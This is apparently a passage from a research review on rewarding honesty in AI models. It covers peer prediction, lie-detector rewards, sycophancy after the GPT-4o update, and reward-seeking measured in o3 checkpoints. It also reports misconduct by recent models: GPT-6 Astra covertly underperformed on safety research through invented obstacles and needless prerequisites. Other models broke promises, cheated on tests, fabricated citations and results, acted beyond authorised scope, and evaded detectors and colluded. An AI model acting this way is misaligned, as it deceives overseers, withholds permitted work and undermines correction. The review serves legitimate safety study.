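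If the rule simply gave one point for matching answers, the models could defeat it by always writing "yes". Their answers would then match every time, compared with 80% of the time if they were honest. Under the logarithmic rule, an expert whose predictions accounted for this arrangement would give B's "yes" a probability of 1 before reading A's answer, so both models would score zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts from the same probabilities, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by being the only one to depart from it, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

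Always writing "yes" is also an equilibrium, because A can't improve the prediction of an answer that never changes. Honesty scores higher, but one model can't reach the honest equilibrium by itself. The expert's estimates also have to reflect how the models are behaving. If the expert kept its original estimates, two models that always wrote "yes" would score 0.47 each time, more than twice the honest average. Qiu and colleagues' scheme includes a reward that would train the expert to give accurate probabilities, but their experiments didn't use it.

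Models could also coordinate on something irrelevant that they can both see. If both wrote "yes" whenever the contract had an even number of pages, an expert that had learned this code could predict B's answer perfectly from A's, and A would score ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes respondents can report only their own answer or a fixed transformation of it.

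The method can reward shared misconceptions even when nobody colludes. If A and B learned the same falsehood from the same text, each can honestly report it and be rewarded for predicting the other, so the method comes closer to rewarding honesty than truth. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool can make honesty approximately the best strategy when participants start from different probabilities. However, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that models that share data and training methods may lack this variety.

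### Tests of peer prediction

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to score answers to the same questions, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the high-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on ratings from an ordinary AI judge restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

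The same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows only recovery from deliberately planted dishonesty. The training also used 120,000 pairs of answers prepared in advance, which gave the model little chance to discover answers that exploit the expert.

In tests without training, weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still separated honest from deceptive answers when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more. The pattern also held for the model that Wen and colleagues had made more misleading through ordinary RLHF.

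With a 500-million-parameter expert, scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16. A developer who switched to the larger expert could therefore end up favouring wrong answers. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method did worst on the kind of factual question that many people ask language models.

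Collusion was also a problem in practice. With four respondents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more respondents were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when the respondents were evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Rewards informed by a lie detector

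A lie detector here is a probe of a model's internal activity that estimates whether the model's answer is deceptive. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether adding a lie detector to the labelling process makes the trained model honest.

The researchers built 65,000 examples in which a user asks a model about its notes on a company. In one, the notes record that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example has one truthful answer and one that contradicts the notes. The researchers trained the detector on a separate 5% of the examples, using correct labels in place of labels from expensive, reliable raters. Cheaper raters, who prefer lies they don't notice, label the rest, and a reliable rater reviews any answer the detector flags.

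Cundy and Gleave simulated these raters by valuing a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the raters choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time (the paper prints 5%, which doesn't fit its values). If the detector catches a share T of all lies and the model can't tell which, a lie is worth 2 − 3T on average, so the truth is worth more when T is above one third.

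Under GRPO, training with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that gave deceptive answers 8% of the time. With a detector that caught about 70%, deception fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy. This required a mostly honest reference copy, which a developer may not have. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own new attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training can also produce a model that still deceives users but evades the detector.

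A detector can be sensitive without sending the reliable raters too many false alarms. On these examples, a detector that caught about 91% of lies wrongly flagged only 1% of truthful answers. Catching 99.8% of lies meant wrongly flagging about a quarter of truthful answers.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that honesty is never the highest-scoring policy under their reward, because an undetected lie still earns more than the truth. The honest models were honest because training didn't find the highest-scoring policy. Using a reward model trained on the exact reward values generally led to more deception, which suggests that stronger learners could lose the benefit. The researchers are unsure what will happen with larger models. Detectors become more accurate as models grow, but larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go unnoticed, and developers of reasoning models now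 tend to use weaker KL penalties.

The test also favoured the detector, because its training and test examples of lies came from the same collection. A developer who wanted to catch a rare kind of deception might have few examples to train on.

### What each design assumes

| Design | What it adds to or substitutes for the rater's verdict | What it assumes | Main training test |
|---|---|---|---|
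| Debate | An opponent's objections | The opponent can find the flaw, and the judge will accept valid objections more readily than false ones | Kenton and colleagues: a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with a weaker judge |
| Peer prediction | Other models' answers | Respondents don't coordinate, and the expert's probabilities match how they behave | Qiu and colleagues: an 8-billion-parameter model on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects |
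| Lie detector | The model's internal activity | Some labels are reliable, and the detector keeps catching most lies as the model changes | Cundy and Gleave: models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one synthetic dataset |

If raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an opponent in a debate can correct them by citing a source they trust. Peer prediction can't correct the mistake if most respondents share it. A lie detector can discourage a model from saying "Sydney" if the model knows that's wrong, but not if it believes the answer. Debate is therefore the only one of the three that can bring in a fact that both the raters and the answering model lacked, but it also depends most on how raters respond to arguments.

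Debate also has the largest training test, though it covered only one subject, and a program could check the final answer. The peer prediction test covered far more subjects but used a much smaller model, and the lie detector test covered only answers that contradicted a set of notes. In each case the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could see whether training had worked. Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether debate's benefits transfer to questions without known answers.

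## Observations of released and frontier models

Most requests to commercial models have no stored answer to check responses against, so developers train these models with a mix of graders, sometimes including users. OpenAI described one such mix in unusual detail after it went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

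OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

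Changes that pass one at a time can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, and each of three new signals scores the agreeing answer 1.5 higher. Each new signal gets a tenth of the total weight, and the primary signal keeps the rest. With one new signal, the correction leads by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.30. With two, its lead falls to 0.10, and with all three, the agreeing answer leads by 0.10.

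OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so its standard evaluations looked good. It also tried the model on a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. These users liked the model, but their approval had the same bias as the reward, which was based on the same kind of judgement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

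ChatGPT's users can supply far more ratings than any laboratory study, and the model still became sycophantic, as theory predicts when most raters share a bias. This is some evidence that collecting more ratings doesn't stop a reward from favouring flattery, but it comes from a single withdrawn update. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give the number of ratings, the weight of the new signal or the behaviour of a model trained without it. The case therefore can't show how much of the flattery was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Two more training runs, one without the signal and one with a tenth of the ratings, would have been much more informative.

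OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help reduce sycophancy if people come to regret being flattered.

### People prefer the model that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and seven open-weight models. On average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

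The averages for the three sets of prompts were 48, 51 and 47, so the headline figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. In the first set, people endorsed the user's action on 39% of general advice questions, so a 48-point gap would put the models at about 87%. For the second set, Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

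These figures compare models with people, not with the answers each model would give if nobody had a stake in them. They are evidence of sycophancy, but they don't establish that a model was misreporting its own view, because it could have learned a lenient view of human conduct and be stating it honestly.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. A warmer tone didn't change them, and neither did telling participants that a person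 had written the reply.

Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. The second result matters for OpenAI's plan because measuring long-term satisfaction by whether people return may also favour sycophancy. However, these participants only stated an intention, just after the conversation.

In the live conversations, participants rated the agreeable model's quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). Such ratings give a model an incentive to agree with users. More participants would have narrowed the interval but not removed that incentive. Asking users to rate honesty instead of quality would not obviously help either, because participants often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

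The people giving these ratings were judging advice about their own conduct. Reddit readers with no part in the dispute had reached the opposite verdict, so outsiders might make better raters for this kind of answer. Using outsiders is unlikely to solve the problem completely, since the comparisons Sharma and colleagues studied also favoured answers that matched the user's views. The experiments were also limited to comparing endorsement with disapproval. They left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval.

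Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their data fit this explanation, but they didn't train any model on the ratings, and the 11 models' training recipes differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

### What a model believes its grader wants

Much of a frontier model's training now uses programs as graders. Flattery doesn't work on them, but a model might still learn to pursue whatever they reward. As long as they reward what the developer wants, such a model is indistinguishable from one that does what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this disposition reward-seeking. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

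They first generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook chapters, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader rewards Python code that builds lists in a single expression, while users prefer explicit loops. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks. The documents describe what each authority rewards but not how a model responds, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

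Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and wrote the code that users preferred. When the researchers instilled only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. Giving the grader and the other authority opposite preferences solves this problem.

For each pair of authorities, the measure is the difference in log-odds

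ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is how often the model shows a feature when it believes the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the alternative. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages, from a reinforcement learning run in the development of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, siding with the grader became more common as training went on, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just absorbing the documents better.

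Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
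| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader and the leadership roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a vivid example, the late checkpoint writes that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure but that the grader only runs unit tests. It calls its plan "explicit deception" and goes ahead with it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

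The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. When it thought the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in only about 9% of runs, even though the documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. That result is encouraging for a developer who wants to reward honesty. Before this fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded completion. An honesty reward could therefore produce excellent scores in training and in similar tests, while the same model might deceive people on tasks where it expects a grader to look only at the result.

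The finding is relevant to the dispute between Wentworth, who expected training to strengthen the pursuit of high ratings, and Tyre, who thought simple honest habits might form first and persist. Sensitivity to the grader rose during this run, which fits Wentworth's view. But the run was a weak test of Tyre's idea because it had no safety training that could have formed such habits early on. The lack of safety training also means that the 87% isn't an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released.

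The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on all four tests, but on three of the tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mostly to that model's weak training. Another weakness is that the documents in the honesty experiment described situations much like the promise task, which may have enlarged the effect.

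Other developers' models have shown signs of the same disposition. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another case, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

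### Honesty in system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its test results. System cards contain some of the few public measurements of honesty at frontier scale, and these measurements show no steady improvement or decline.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, for several faults on prompts resembling ordinary traffic. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that overconfident answers became more common, while the model much less often invented tool results or presented partial answers as complete. A single honesty score could have hidden both changes. OpenAI suspected that the increases might come from its detector raising more false alarms on the new model. Extra false alarms are a serious problem when the fault being measured is rare. If 1% of answers are truly overconfident and the detector's false-alarm rate rises from 1%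 to 2%, the measured rate goes from about 2% to about 3% with no change in the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI had it redo real coding tasks from the company's staff, and in about 1 in 400 it did something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* lists made-up research results as one of OpenAI's examples. OpenAI blamed overeagerness to complete tasks and a permissive reading of instructions. A fault this rare is hard to train away even with a good grader, because if training samples eight answers per prompt, only about 2% of those groups of eight would contain an instance.

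METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes in its coding tests more than any other public model it had evaluated. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of 11.3 hours half of the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It considered neither figure reliable. A training grader that didn't notice the cheating would have given it full reward.

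OpenAI has also begun to publish reports of individual incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A program that checked only for correct names and a working link would have accepted the answer despite its dishonest citation. In another incident, a model failed to find earnings figures for a Californian county, invented some and attributed them to a legitimate source.

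### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and in some tests misstated what it had done. It also did more than users had authorised, without asking first. The press accounts give no rates, so the size of the change is unknown.

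In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that developers have to balance keeping a model within scope against avoiding "laziness", meaning that the model gives up when it meets friction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying within scope and at telling users what it had done.

One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks also rewards it for claiming to have finished them, unless something checks the claim. OpenAI has not said that this happened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company plans to look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

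Rewarding accurate reports of an agent's actions is easier than rewarding honesty in general, because a developer can often log what the agent did and compare its report with the log. The log doesn't show why the agent acted or how confident it was. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest a risk that the model will learn to report accurately only where it expects someone to check.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section, "Blocker Deception", about obstacles that a model meets in its work. According to the safety overview, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so the similar scores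 are weaker evidence of similar honesty in ordinary use.

### A grader that favoured concealment

Developers rarely publish enough to link a model's dishonest behavior to the reward that caused it. OpenAI came closest in a November 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, which it had released that September. Its researchers had noticed that Astra made oddly little progress on AI safety research. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself.

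To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. In each pair, variable names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

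The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 after it also removed runs whose written reasoning included an intention to hold back secretly. The gap fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor for stated decisions to deceive would therefore have missed most of the effect. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

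The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points during training. OpenAI also found that in certain tests, one of its reinforcement learning graders scored covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and full completion of the task. This resembles the flaw in right-or-wrong grading, which never rewards a model for saying "I don't know". If openly refusing part of a task scores lower than covertly underperforming on it, a model that is reluctant to help gets a higher score by hiding its reluctance.

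Even so, OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. It also suspected a set of examples used in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written answers. Training on that set made models more likely to invent permission problems and to stop work on safety grounds. When OpenAI subtracted the set's estimated effect from Astra's weights, the gap disappeared, but other experiments didn't show that the set could account for the behaviour by itself. The grader and the examples may have caused it together, or there may be another cause that OpenAI hasn't identified. Outsiders can't see the graders or the training data, so they can do little more than compare finished models that differ in many ways. Only OpenAI could run the decisive experiment, which would be to repeat Astra's reinforcement learning with that one grader corrected and everything else unchanged.
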